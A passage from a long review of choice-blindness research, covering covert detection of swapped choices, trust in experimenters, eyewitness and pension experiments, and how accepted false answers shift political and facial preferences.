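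According to Grassi and colleagues, a 2023 paper by the same Lund researchers found that pupils also widened on undetected swaps, though less than on detected ones. The Lund team suggested that participants were making more mental effort without being aware of the manipulation. Grassi and colleagues replied that the Lund study had no memory test, so its "undetected" swaps probably included some that people had noticed but not mentioned, as well as some they had missed. They also noted that people took longer to respond when they accepted a swapped face than when they saw their real choice, which may indicate some awareness.

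Both sets of results would make sense if people noticed some unreported swaps and missed others. Where they had noticed nearly all of them, as with the photographs, reported and unreported swaps should look alike. Where they had missed many, the average for unreported swaps should fall between the averages for reported swaps and for trials without a swap. The Tübingen samples were also small, and Grassi and colleagues admit that they could have overlooked a real difference between reported and unreported swaps. They are right that covert detection occurs, but their conclusion that the results "suggest no failure of detection" goes further than their second experiment allows.

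### Brain scans

Grassi and colleagues also support their view with a brain-imaging study led by Vogel, who scanned 57 people at Lund while they chose between faces. Grassi and colleagues say that swap trials produced activity in areas that respond to errors and surprise, including the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula. But Vogel reports in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (2024) that this activity accompanied swaps people detected. When they failed to detect a swap, he found no extra activity anywhere, only reduced activity towards the back of the brain.

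If people had silently noticed most of the swaps they accepted, we would expect at least some of the error response on those trials. Its absence is only weak evidence against covert detection as a general explanation, because a scanner can miss a small response and averaging can hide the responses of a few people who noticed but said nothing.

In a separate analysis, Vogel looked at the moments when participants silently explained a swapped choice they had accepted. Brain areas used to think about other people's minds were more active than when participants explained a real choice, as were areas linked to memory checking and deliberate control. He suggests that participants had to work harder because a true memory of the choice conflicted with a false belief about it. Someone knowingly inventing a reason for the wrong face might need the same extra effort, so this finding fits either account.

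### Politeness and trust in the experimenter

The oldest explanation for silence is politeness. A participant who objects to a swapped card has to suggest that the experimenter made a mistake or cheated, over a choice as trivial as which stranger looks nicer. Researchers have tested this explanation by giving participants questionnaires on compliance, the tendency to go along with other people's requests, and on social desirability, the wish to make a good impression. If politeness explained choice blindness, people with high scores should object less often.

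Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues say in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025) that these traits have consistently failed to explain who detects swaps, while Grassi and colleagues call the results mixed. Either way, the questionnaires cannot rule out covert detection, because people can notice a swap and keep quiet for reasons other than wanting to please. Most people in Tübingen who explained their silence said they thought the mistake was their own or that the wrong picture was intended, not that they were being polite.

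Marchant and colleagues varied how much participants trusted the experimenter. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer. For about two thirds of them, a fake Windows error interrupted the task, and an actor posing as a researcher came to fix it. He acted confident and capable with some students, but admitted to others that he didn't really know how to deal with such errors. At the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher clicked a button saying they had chosen the other card, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one. The groups had not differed before the error. By the last swap, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

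The team replicated the effect with 41 students who met an actor in the waiting room and with 442 people online who read different welcome messages, but in both cases the difference was clear only at the first swap. People who had reason to doubt the researchers also objected slightly more often when nothing had been swapped.

Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a noisy signal that something is amiss, and that people report it only when the signal passes a threshold. Someone who trusts the experimenter sets a high threshold and ignores a weak signal, or blames themselves. Someone who expects mistakes sets it lower, so they catch more swaps and raise more false alarms. On this account, many people have a faint sense that something is off but not one strong enough to act on, so they are neither blind to the swap nor hiding what they know.

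Research on inattentional blindness, the failure to see something unexpected while attending to something else, suggests the same thing. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, people who said they had noticed nothing unusual could still guess the colour or position of the unexpected object better than chance. They tended to answer "no" when unsure.

### When people are told to look

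If people keep quiet about swaps out of politeness, they should speak up when their task is to report them. Vogel, Johansson and colleagues announced the first experiment of this kind in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* (2022), and Vogel's thesis gives the details. Two hundred people chose between faces online, with eight swaps each. The half who received no warning missed 58% of the swaps. The other half were told that swaps would happen and asked to catch them, but still missed 24%.

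Nobody in the second group could have thought that the wrong faces were a secret part of the experiment, or worried about offending anyone by clicking the button. Some may have lost concentration, as people do in online studies, but they would still have failed to notice the swap. The 2005 team's prediction about explicit instructions was broadly right, but participants still missed about a quarter of the swaps.

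The fall from 58% to 24% is harder to interpret. Some people in the unwarned group may have noticed swaps and let them pass, while others may have missed swaps they would have caught if they had paid closer attention. The experiment cannot show how many people did each.

### How much is blindness?

The proportions depend on the materials. With colour photographs on a screen, people seem to have missed few swaps. With grey faces on a screen, people in Tübingen reported about 60% of swaps and, by the rough correction, seem to have silently noticed another 17% and missed about 20%. Vogel's participants missed a similar share, 24%, while looking for swaps, but the conditions differed and the agreement may be partly luck.

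These proportions don't transfer directly to the 2005 card trick, because Grassi, Pärnamets and Vogel all used screens, where people can easily blame a wrong picture on a wrong key press or a software fault. A person who sees the experimenter slide their chosen card across the table has no such explanation. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to such tricks, although they see no reason why covert detection should happen only on computers. They suggest that a good trick may instead persuade people that they have misremembered.

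A passing doubt about the card does not fit neatly under either blindness or silence. Suppose a man thinks for a moment that the woman he chose had shorter hair, but he has just watched the experimenter pass him the card, so he decides he must be mistaken. He noticed something, but he sincerely believes this was his choice, and any reasons he gives for it are confabulated. He therefore counts as choice-blind, unlike someone who knows the card is wrong and plays along.

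### When others take silence for agreement

When others rely on a person to object to a mistake, it makes little difference at first why the person stays silent. If a police officer tells a witness "this is the man you picked out" and shows her the wrong photograph, an innocent man is in trouble whether she fails to notice, doubts her memory or doesn't like to contradict the officer. If she also describes what she recognised about him, her description will make the mistake look more convincing.

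The same would apply to software that acts on someone's behalf, though this is an inference, since none of these experiments involved an AI. Suppose Priya tells an AI agent to book the 9.40 train and the confirmation says 7.10. She may notice the time and assume she tapped the wrong line, which is much what people in Tübingen concluded about their keys. She then gets up early, and the agent's record shows that she saw the booking and did not dispute it, so someone checking it later would find no sign that the agent had made the mistake.

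The reason for the silence matters to anyone trying to prevent it. People who notice and hold back might speak up if objecting were easy and implied no blame, or if they knew the system sometimes got things wrong. Marchant's results suggest that knowing this helps, at least for a while. People who never noticed would need something else, such as a record of their original choice beside the result.

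## When do people catch a swap?

German schoolchildren caught about 10% of swaps on the spot in one experiment, while mock eyewitnesses caught 80% of the first swaps in another. The experiments counted detections differently and used different materials, which explains part of the gap. The rest seems to depend on how well people remember their choice, how closely they look at the result, and whether they think the person showing it to them could be wrong.

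### Memory and confidence

People might miss a swap because they have forgotten what they chose. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, tested this with ratings instead of choices. Eighty-eight people, mostly psychology students, rated how sympathetic 20 women's faces were on a scale from 1 to 10. Two seconds after each rating, the computer showed the face again with their rating, and for ten of the faces they typed their reasons for the rating. For three of those ten, the computer had changed the rating by three points.

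Participants objected to 107 of the 264 altered ratings, or 40.5%. (The paper's abstract gives this as the share they missed, but by its counts it is the share they caught.) After a few questionnaires, the researchers told them that some ratings had been altered and asked them to recall their original ones. They recalled 46% exactly, whether or not the computer had altered them, and gave the altered number in fewer than 3% of cases. They recalled their original rating 43% of the time when they had missed the alteration and 52% when they had caught it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

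So most people who missed an alteration had not permanently forgotten their original rating. This agrees with the French interview study, in which students could recover a choice they would otherwise not have consulted. But a participant who had forgotten her rating could have looked at the face again, felt the same about it and given the same number, which would look like memory. The alterations also shifted the remembered ratings slightly in the direction of the change.

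Participants who were more confident in their recalled ratings were more often right. They rated their confidence afterwards, so this is weak evidence on whether people who are sure of a choice when they make it are harder to fool. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2016 study of facial identity in which greater confidence in a decision was associated with more detection. Jam shoppers who had rated the two samples further apart also caught more swaps, but tea shoppers who had done so did not.

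### Witnesses who wait two days

In a British case, a witness at an identity parade said "I think it's number six". The officer wrote down number seven, who was the suspect, and read the sentence back. Neither the witness nor the solicitor who was present objected, and the defendant's solicitor found the mistake only two years later, while going through the tapes for an appeal.

*This Is the Person You Selected* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) describes this case and a series of experiments based on it. In three of the experiments, 57 people in total watched four short films of minor crimes and picked each person in the film from a set of six photographs. Within half a second, the screen showed the photograph they had supposedly picked. For two or four of the 16 choices, it was the wrong one. Participants caught between 65% and 68% of these swaps at the time. When the researchers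 described the trick afterwards, nearly everyone said they had noticed it, although the researchers counted any "yes" as noticing.

In another experiment, 52 people waited 48 hours, then imagined a judge in court asking why they believed the person they had chosen was the culprit. Two of the four photographs showed someone they had not chosen. Participants caught 31.7% of these swaps at the time, and 60.6% counting those they reported afterwards.

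Besides the delay, these participants had to imagine a courtroom and answered different questions at the end. Still, forgetting is the most likely reason for so large a fall. All 12 people who caught the first swap had identified the right culprits two days earlier in the line-ups that the researchers later swapped, while the others had been right 84% of the time. People can miss a swap without forgetting, as the ratings experiment showed, but forgetting probably makes a miss more likely. Real witnesses wait much longer than two days. Even under American laws meant to speed up trials, a trial usually begins at least 90 days after the arrest.

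The researchers had also expected people to catch more swaps when a choice had a correct answer than when it was a matter of taste. But when they asked 34 people to choose the most sympathetic character in each film, 73.5% caught the one swap at the time, a little more than in the identification experiments. Only three of the 34 had chosen a criminal. Many seemed to have chosen by role, such as the victim, and someone who knows she chose the victim can easily notice that she has been given a bystander.

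### Knowledge and attention

McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, tested a more consequential decision by asking people in Ireland to invest an imaginary pension, using material modelled on real brochures. In each of five rounds, participants divided their money among three to six funds from a list of ten to twelve. About five seconds after handing in the form, they saw their portfolio on a screen and explained each fund. The experimenters had replaced one fund with a similar one in the second round, and one with a much riskier or safer fund in the fourth. The session ended as soon as a participant noticed.

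Of 98 people, 24 caught the first swap, and 25 of the remaining 74 caught the second, so people caught 28.5% of all the swaps carried out. If the 24 who caught the first swap, which was harder to catch, would also have caught the second, the figure rises to 37.2%.

Participants who knew more about finance were more likely to catch a swap. Each extra correct answer on a short quiz was associated with a rise of 8 percentage points in the chance of catching one, and each extra minute spent on the portfolio with a rise of 4 points. Each additional fund lowered the chance by 6 points, as expected with more lines to check. People who already had a pension were 25 points less likely to notice, and McLaughlin and Somerville suggest that they may have been less interested in the task.

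The evidence that expertise helps people catch a swap is weak. The analysis included ten factors but only 98 people, and before it adjusted for the other factors, financial knowledge was almost unrelated to detection (a correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be perfect). The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody stood to lose money.

The explanations suggest that many participants were not reading the screen closely. Of the 115 explanations that followed a missed swap, 62% fitted the fund the participant had originally chosen and 20% contradicted that choice. One participant, who had picked a low-risk fund of American and European bonds, praised the boom in Asia.

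*Choice Blindness in a Military Setting*, published online by the journal Human Factors on 27 April 2026, examines the effect in applied military contexts. Based on the pension results, the knowledge soldiers gain in training may help them notice a swap, while familiarity with routine tasks may make them less attentive, but this is a guess from one study of civilians.

Facial expression also affects how often people notice a swap. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) had 60 students in China choose the more attractive of two women. Each student saw 15 pairs of neutral faces and 15 pairs of sad ones, one set after the other, with three swaps in each set. They caught 34.4% of the neutral swaps and 17.8% of the sad ones, including swaps they reported only afterwards. Other people had rated the two sets about equally similar, so the sad faces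 were not simply harder to tell apart. In a second experiment with 60 other students, happy faces made no significant difference.

Wang and colleagues think that people find sad faces less attractive and so take in less of their detail. In support, they found that students who mentioned fewer facial features when explaining their choices of sad faces than of neutral ones also tended to catch fewer swaps of sad faces. This unplanned analysis cannot show which came first. The study also concerns the mood of the face, not of the person choosing, so it doesn't show whether a sad or anxious person is easier to mislead.

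### Does it help if the choice matters?

Believing that a choice will have real consequences does not seem to help people catch a swap. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16, who chose between pictures of classroom chairs, school T-shirts, vending machines and other items. The researchers told half of them that their headmaster wanted to make changes and would use their answers. The swap always involved the chairs, which other pupils had rated as the most important item. Pupils who believed that their choice counted caught 11.1% of the swaps at the time, and the others caught 9.5%. With later reports included, the figures were 57.8% and 54.8%.

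A second experiment, with 117 children aged 7 to 10, gave inconsistent results. The researchers asked some questions about preference, such as which of two toy animals a child liked better, and some about fact, such as which animal was faster. They treated the preferences as more personally relevant. With toys, older children caught 63% of the swaps after a question about preference and 52% after one about fact. With erasers shaped like animals or food, they caught 50% after a question about preference and 65% after one about fact. Younger children showed no difference with toys, but with erasers they caught more swaps after questions about preference. It is also debatable whether a child cares more about which toy is nicer than about which animal is faster.

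By contrast, Wang and colleagues report a 2016 finding by Somerville and McGowan that people missed far fewer swaps when they had a strong overall preference for what they were choosing. The two results may not conflict, because a choice can matter to someone who has no strong preference between the options. A pupil may care a great deal about getting new chairs but hardly mind which of two chairs the school buys. On this reading, a clear preference helps people catch swaps more than high stakes do, though no study here has compared the two directly.

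Age has made little difference so far. Pupils aged 11 to 13 did no better or worse than those aged 14 to 16. The younger children in the second experiment caught around half of the toy swaps at the time, far more than the adolescents, but they were talking to an experimenter while the adolescents wrote their reasons on paper. Among the 442 adults in Marchant's online experiment, younger people were slightly more likely to object, but age explained less than 1% of the variation.

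### Signs that the experimenter could be wrong

The clearest way to raise detection without telling people about the trick is to give them a reason to doubt whoever is running the experiment. In Marchant and colleagues' first experiment, students were much more likely to object at the next swap if an actor had fumbled a computer error than if he had handled it confidently. Of the students who saw him handle it confidently, 11% objected, about the same as the 13% in a third group that saw no error. Marchant and colleagues infer that people assume from the start that experimenters make no mistakes.

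The second experiment introduced doubt outside the task. In the waiting room, the actor posed as another participant and talked for a few minutes about the laboratory's reputation, either praising or criticizing it. At the first swap, five of the 20 students who heard criticism objected, and none of the 21 who heard praise did. The samples were small, but the results of the larger online experiment were in the same direction.

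These signs of incompetence did not affect how confident students were in their choices. Students in every group seem to have known their own preferences equally well, but some groups blamed the experimenter more readily. No group caught more than half of the swaps. The effect also faded, perhaps because most of the pictures students saw were correct and gradually restored their trust.

A warning has to be about the right thing to help people catch a swap. Half of the pension participants read that employers might cheat their staff by changing their pension choices. This made no difference to detection, perhaps because it gave them no reason to suspect the experimenters. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (2018) compared a warning that errors might occur, given before people saw the altered result, with the same warning given after it. People warned early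 noticed sooner but not more often. Explicit instructions helped much more in Vogel's experiment, where people whose task was to catch swaps missed 24% of them, compared with 58% for people without that task.

### When it is reasonable to blame your memory

Someone who looks at a picture and feels that it is not the one they chose has two explanations to weigh. Either somebody has swapped it, or their memory has slipped. Marchant and colleagues suggest that people weigh these explanations roughly as probability theory says they should, starting from how likely they thought a swap was in the first place. In its simplest form:

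odds of a swap = prior odds of a swap × how much better a swap explains the mismatch than a slip of memory does

The prior odds are the odds of a swap before the person feels any mismatch. Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that a person is 200 times as likely to feel a mismatch after a swap as without one, which makes the feeling strong evidence. If they think one choice in 10,000 gets swapped, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 200 gives odds of about 0.02 to 1, or a 2% chance of a swap. If they think one choice in 100 gets swapped, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 200 gives about 2 to 1, or a 67% chance.

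If every swap made people feel a mismatch, and memory errors caused the same feeling in one of every 200 ordinary choices, then about 51 of 10,000 choices would feel wrong when only one was swapped. Memory errors would account for 50 of them. If 100 of the 10,000 choices were swapped, about 150 would feel wrong, and two thirds of those would be real swaps. The feeling and the person's memory are the same in both cases, and only the number of swaps differs.

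When a reliable source contradicts your memory, it is therefore reasonable to conclude "I must have misremembered." Suppose Amira remembers sending her brother £200, but her bank statement says £250. Banks seldom get this wrong and she often muddles sums, so she is right to doubt herself first. But if someone has tampered with the payment, the same reasoning will lead her to miss it. People could also doubt themselves rather than an AI tool with a long record of accuracy, though that is an inference from the model.

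In the model, an incompetent experimenter raises the prior odds of a swap, and a two-day delay weakens the evidence because memory slips become more common. If the ratio in the example fell from 200 to 20, a person who expected one swap in 100 would put the chance of a swap at about 17% instead of 67%. The model also predicts that people who expect mistakes will raise more false alarms. In the online experiment, they objected to 3.9% of the correct pictures, compared with 2.4% among those who had read that the team was highly competent.

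Nobody has shown that people do this calculation, even roughly. The model also starts with a felt mismatch, so it doesn't cover people who never looked closely enough to feel one, as may have happened with the sad faces. People may also decide whether to object partly by how awkward it would be. Marchant and colleagues acknowledge that their actor could have changed this awkwardness as well as the odds, since it is easier to correct someone who has just admitted to being out of his depth.

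### Why some people catch several and others none

In Wang's experiment with neutral faces, people caught 34% of swaps on average, but 27 of the 60 missed all three. If every swap had an independent 34% chance of detection, about 17 people would have missed all three (0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66, or about 29%). This suggests that not everyone had the same one-in-three chance of catching each swap.

| Neutral swaps caught, out of three | People expected if each swap had an independent 34% chance | People observed |
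|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 27 |
| One | 27 | 13 |
| Two | 14 | 12 |
| Three | 2 | 8 |

More students caught none of the swaps or all three than expected by chance, so detection was concentrated in some of the students. The delayed witnesses showed the same pattern. Of the 12 who caught the first swap, nine caught the second, compared with 12 of the 40 who missed the first.

Some people may catch more swaps than others because they are more observant or more willing to speak up. Or everyone may start out alike, and those who happen to catch one swap become suspicious and look harder at the rest. Marchant and colleagues describe a rise in detection over successive swaps as well documented, citing *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) among other studies. In the ratings experiment, detection rose from 35% at the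 first alteration to 47% at the third. But among 20 people in one of the eyewitness experiments, it fell from 80% to 50%.

Wang's counts fit both explanations. They match a group in which 40% of people never notice a swap and the rest catch 57% of swaps. They also match a group in which everyone has a 23% chance of catching each swap until they first catch one, and about a 70% chance afterwards. Students did no better on their second set of faces than on their first, which counts against lasting suspicion. However, they did five minutes of arithmetic between the two sets, which may have been enough to make them less suspicious.

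These explanations lead to very different predictions for a long series of swaps. If people have an independent 34% chance of noticing each swap, only about 2% would miss ten in a row. If everyone starts with a 23% chance, about 7% would. If 40% of people never notice swaps, that 40% would miss all ten and any that followed. These figures are extrapolated from three swaps per person, and no experiment here followed the same people long enough to show which explanation is right.

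A group is more likely to catch a swap than any one of its members. If a firm altered the same item on every customer's order, the observant customers would probably notice soon and could tell the others. But if it altered only the orders of people who had never complained, it would be choosing those least likely to notice.

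## Do people come to want what they were told they chose?

A shopper who accepts the wrong jam at a market stall may still prefer the one they first chose. To find out whether a swap changes what people want, researchers have to ask them again later, without another swap. They have done this with faces and political opinions, and in several studies people's preferences moved towards the option they had been falsely told they chose. The political studies grew out of two surveys in which the Lund team reversed people's answers.

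### Reversed answers about right and wrong

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) surveyed 160 people they stopped in a park. About half rated general moral principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible. The rest rated statements about current issues, such as whether the state should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Both groups used a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

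The researchers printed the first page's statements on a slip of paper and lightly glued it over a second set with the opposite meaning. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off. When they turned back to the first page, their ratings were now beside the reversed statements, so that "forbidden", for example, had become "permitted". The experimenter had them read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, checked what each rating implied ("so you do agree that...?") and asked them to explain it.

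Participants caught 41% of the reversals at the time and about 47% including those they reported later. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one of their two reversals. Hardly anyone suspected a trick, and those who objected usually said they must have misread the question.

Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. All three agreed that 53% of the participants had, at least once, clearly argued for the opposite of their original view. People who had given a strong rating tended to argue strongly for the reverse. They were also more likely to notice the reversal, but participants still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the very ends of the scale.

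### Swedish voters

The second survey took place late in Sweden's 2010 election campaign, during a close race between a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports on 160 people in Malmö and Lund who had not yet voted. Participants marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line running from certain support for one coalition to certain support for the other, with "undecided" in the middle. They then rated 12 issues on which the coalitions disagreed, such as petrol tax and the wealth tax.

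While 113 of the participants filled in the form, the experimenter watched and secretly completed a second answer sheet that favoured the opposing coalition. The sheet had a sticky back, so he could use his notebook to press it over the original answers. He altered 6.8 of the 12 answers on average. Participants explained about four of the altered answers and corrected 22% of those. Everyone who made a correction said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected the researchers.

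The experimenter and the participant then added up the answers using a coloured overlay. For 92% of the participants, the total favoured the coalition they had not supported, and all of them accepted the score as their own. When they marked their voting intention again, it had moved by an average of 16 mm towards the false score. Among the 47 people whose answers the experimenter had not altered, it moved by less than 2 mm.

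Hall and colleagues concluded that 48% of the participants were willing to consider changing coalition, compared with the 10% of voters whom the polls showed as undecided. The 48% combines several groups:

| Change in voting intention | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| From one coalition to the other | 10% |
| From a coalition to undecided | 19% |
| From undecided to a coalition | 6% |
| Undecided both times | 12% |

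The contrast with the polls is too strong, because 18% of the participants were undecided before anyone altered an answer. The 29% who left the coalition they had started with are a better measure of the trick's effect, and that is still a large share so close to an election. But they marked the second line minutes after adding up their scores with the experimenter, who then explained the trick, so the study cannot show whether anyone would have voted differently.

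### Voters who did not move

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) adapted the Swedish survey to the second round of Argentina's 2015 presidential election, between the governing party's Daniel Scioli and the opposition's Mauricio Macri. Magicians first questioned 56 people in the streets of Buenos Aires. Participants caught 40% of the altered answers they discussed, but nobody who had named a candidate switched, whereas about five people would have at the Swedish rate of 10%.

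The team then ran the survey online, and 3,106 people finished it. The website reversed two answers for most of them and told everyone that a complex algorithm had placed them closer to the candidate they opposed. Participants accepted 55% of the reversed answers. Yet only 5% changed their vote, compared with 3.9% of a control group whose answers were left alone. The difference was not statistically significant.

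The Argentine and Swedish results may differ partly because the studies measured voting intention differently. Swedish voters marked a line, and the largest group of movers went from a coalition to the undecided middle. Argentine voters picked from a list of candidates and ways of withholding a vote, which would hide any smaller shift. But this difference doesn't explain why none of the voters in Buenos Aires crossed over. When the researchers asked them why, they mostly mentioned strong feelings against the other party or said that the questions had missed what mattered to them. In Sweden too, about half of the people who ignored the false score cited their ideological identity or how they had voted before.

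*Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020) describes a study that made people's answers more moderate instead of reversing them. Six weeks before the 2016 election, the researchers asked people in New York whether traits such as "diplomatic" and "experienced" better fitted Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. They then moved many of the answers towards the middle for 69 of the 122 people in the analysis. These 69 people corrected only 12% of the altered answers they discussed, and 94% justified their overall score when told it was "open-minded". One person who had strongly favoured Trump explained that both candidates were in the middle and that he didn't really stand for either.

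Their opinions of the candidates did not shift to match the altered answers. People with altered answers saw as wide a gap in competence between Clinton and Trump as people with unaltered ones. A second version, run online with 498 people who corrected 41% of the alterations, also found no significant change in which candidate they preferred. Voters can evidently defend an answer they didn't give about a candidate's diplomacy without revising their view of the candidate, perhaps because they never based that view on the 12 traits.

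### Separating the belief from the act of choosing

Since the 1950s, psychologists have reported that people like an option more after choosing it and like the rejected one less. If choosing itself changes preferences, researchers studying swaps need to separate this effect from the effect of a false belief about what was chosen. Suppose Ines chooses face A, and the experimenter hands her face B as her choice. She should now like A more if the act of choosing changes her preferences, but B more if her belief about what she chose changes them.

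There is also a statistical problem, which Chen and Risen identified in 2010. In the usual experiment, people rate some paintings, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate them all again. The chosen painting's rating rises and the rejected one's falls. But ratings are imprecise, and a person who gave both paintings a 6 may have liked one slightly more all along. They are likely to choose that one and to rate it higher the second time. Chen and Risen showed this by having some people rate the paintings twice before choosing. The rating of the painting they later chose had already risen, so the choice could not have caused the rise.

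Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, avoided this problem by swapping the chosen and rejected faces after some choices. Any real taste that a choice reveals favours the face the person pointed at, so it cannot explain a move towards the other face. The researchers selected which choices to swap at random, so the unswapped choices show how often people change their minds anyway.

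Forty people chose between 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter used the card trick to swap three of each person's choices. When participants chose between the same pairs again, with no swaps, they picked the same face as before in 93.3% of the pairs that had not been swapped but in only 56.6% of those that had. The second figure includes the third of swaps that participants noticed. Counting only the missed swaps could exaggerate the effect, because people with weak preferences may both miss more swaps and change their minds more easily. After a missed swap, participants repeated their original choice only 43.8% of the time, so they chose the face they had first rejected more often than not.

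Taya and colleagues pointed out a weakness in the ratings that the Lund team collected alongside these choices. Right after explaining a choice, participants rated the supposedly chosen face first and the other face second. Someone who wanted to save effort could give the first face the higher mark, and this could affect what they said and chose later. In the experiment by Taya's team, 32 people in Singapore rated the faces one by one, in random order, about six minutes after choosing.

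The shift was smaller but still there. On a standardised scale, participants rated the face they had originally chosen above the one they had rejected by 0.68 when they had only made a choice, by 0.91 when they had also explained a real choice, and by 0.38 when they had explained a swapped one. Swaps weakened the original preference but did not, on average, reverse it. Explaining a real choice seems to have strengthened the preference, although participants also saw the face again while they explained it.

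### A week later

The Singapore effect did not last. When 25 of the participants rated the faces again about two weeks later, the three gaps were almost identical, at 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55.

Changes to political opinions lasted longer. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with 140 and 232 people at Lund. Participants rated 12 policy proposals on a tablet, such as whether the state should take over schools from local councils. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them, two of which the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could change any answer, and they corrected about half of the false ones. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later. Nobody told them about the trick until the end.

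The table shows how often their new rating fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original one. The column for all swaps averages the rates for accepted and corrected swaps, weighted by the number of each.

| Experiment and time | Answers not swapped | Swaps corrected | Swaps accepted | All swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, minutes later | 11% | 10% | 73% | about 43% |
| First, a week later | 12% | 10% | 41% | about 26% |
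| Second, minutes later | 13% | 6% | 67% | about 36% |
| Second, a week later | 17% | 8% | 47% | about 27% |

The fairest comparison is between all the swapped answers and the unaltered ones, because the software decided which answers to swap, but participants decided which swaps to accept. By this comparison, a single false answer still had an effect a week later, though a good part of it had faded.

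The studies differ in too many ways to show why opinions kept more of the change than faces did. One possibility is that people think or talk about school policy during the week but have little reason to think again about a stranger's face. The Singapore study also had a small sample, so it could have missed a modest lasting effect.

### Had people changed their minds, or did they not care?

People sometimes change their minds between two surveys, but not often enough to explain these results. In the Argentine online study, participants wanted to change about 7% of the answers the researchers had not altered. In Lund, unswapped answers crossed the midpoint 11% to 17% of the time, much less often than swapped ones.

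Indifference is harder to rule out. Someone with no view on a policy can defend either side and won't mind which answer is on the form. The moral survey's count excluded neutral answers, and when people missed a reversal, their original answer was on average more than two points from the middle of the nine-point scale. In Lund, unswapped answers also moved by only a millimetre or two on average, which would be odd if people were marking the line at random.

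Yet the people who accepted a false answer had been less sure of their original one. In the first Lund experiment, their confidence averaged 56 out of 100, compared with 70 for answers they corrected, and in the second it averaged 58 and 77. Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that opinions open to reversal are not real opinions, because it would imply that half of Swedes have no articulated view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. That implication would be uncomfortable for pollsters, but it could still be true.

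The middle position fits the data best. Many people have a real opinion but hold it loosely and know the arguments on both sides. Nadia may lean towards privacy over surveillance and still understand why the police want to read suspects' emails. If her form shows that she supports surveillance, she already knows how to argue for it. Social Science Space's summary of an interview with Johansson reports that political swaps worked especially well when there was a reasonable case for the other opinion.

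### Why a false answer would change a real opinion

The Lund researchers favour an explanation from the psychologist Daryl Bem, who proposed that people learn their own attitudes partly as an observer would, by watching what they do. Nadia sees her mark beside "agree" and infers that she agrees. She may also half remember marking the other side. If she weighs her memory and the form equally, her next answer should fall about halfway between them. The Lund participants' answers fell roughly there a few minutes after they accepted a swap. Strandberg and colleagues consider this a reasonable response to strange evidence.

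According to cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger developed in the 1950s, people are uncomfortable holding inconsistent beliefs and adjust one to fit the other. Having just defended surveillance, Nadia would find it uncomfortable to go on opposing it, so she would come to oppose it less. But someone who has noticed nothing wrong has no obvious conflict to resolve. Rieznik and colleagues found that participants gave an average confidence of 74 out of 100 to false answers they had accepted and 80 to similarly moderate answers that were really theirs. This hints that some participants did feel a conflict, but lower confidence is not the same as discomfort, which none of these studies measured.

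People may also persuade themselves with the reasons they invent. In a 1954 experiment by Janis and King, participants who argued aloud for an assigned estimate moved towards it more than passive participants did. The speakers knew that the position was not their own, whereas people defending a swapped answer usually don't notice the swap.

Strandberg and colleagues tested the role of reasons by dividing participants at random. Half read each of the four answers aloud and said where their mark was and which side it put them on. The other half did the same and also explained why they held that view. Among people who accepted a false answer, the combined results of the two experiments give these average shifts towards it on the 100 mm scale:

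| | Stated the answer only | Also gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes later | about 20 mm | about 30 mm |
| A week later | about 10 mm | about 20 mm |

People who gave no reasons still shifted, so the shift does not require inventing reasons. This supports Bem's account, in which seeing the answer as one's own is enough. People who gave reasons shifted more, which suggests that self-persuasion adds to the effect. The comparison is weak evidence about dissonance, because defending a view aloud could increase discomfort as well as supply arguments.

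The evidence that reasons matter is weaker than it looks in the table. People who had to explain their answers corrected more of the false ones, by about ten percentage points in each experiment, so those who still accepted a false answer may have been easier to sway to begin with. Across all the swapped answers, corrected or not, people who gave reasons moved only about 3 mm further than the others, and the difference was not significant in either experiment. However, people's initial confidence did not predict how far they shifted, so low initial confidence does not account for the gap.

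In the second experiment, participants spent between 36 and 255 seconds explaining their reasons. Among those who accepted the false answer, the length of the explanation had no detectable effect on the size of the shift. Perhaps the effect depends on giving an explanation, however short. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that explaining a view to another person may also work as a public commitment, which people then feel bound to keep.

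### Could one accepted swap make the next one easier?

If accepting a swapped answer changes what a person wants, the effect could reinforce itself. Nadia accepts a form that says she supports surveillance, and her opinion moves towards it. The next time someone presents that answer as hers, she is less likely to object because it is closer to what she now thinks, and accepting it moves her opinion further.

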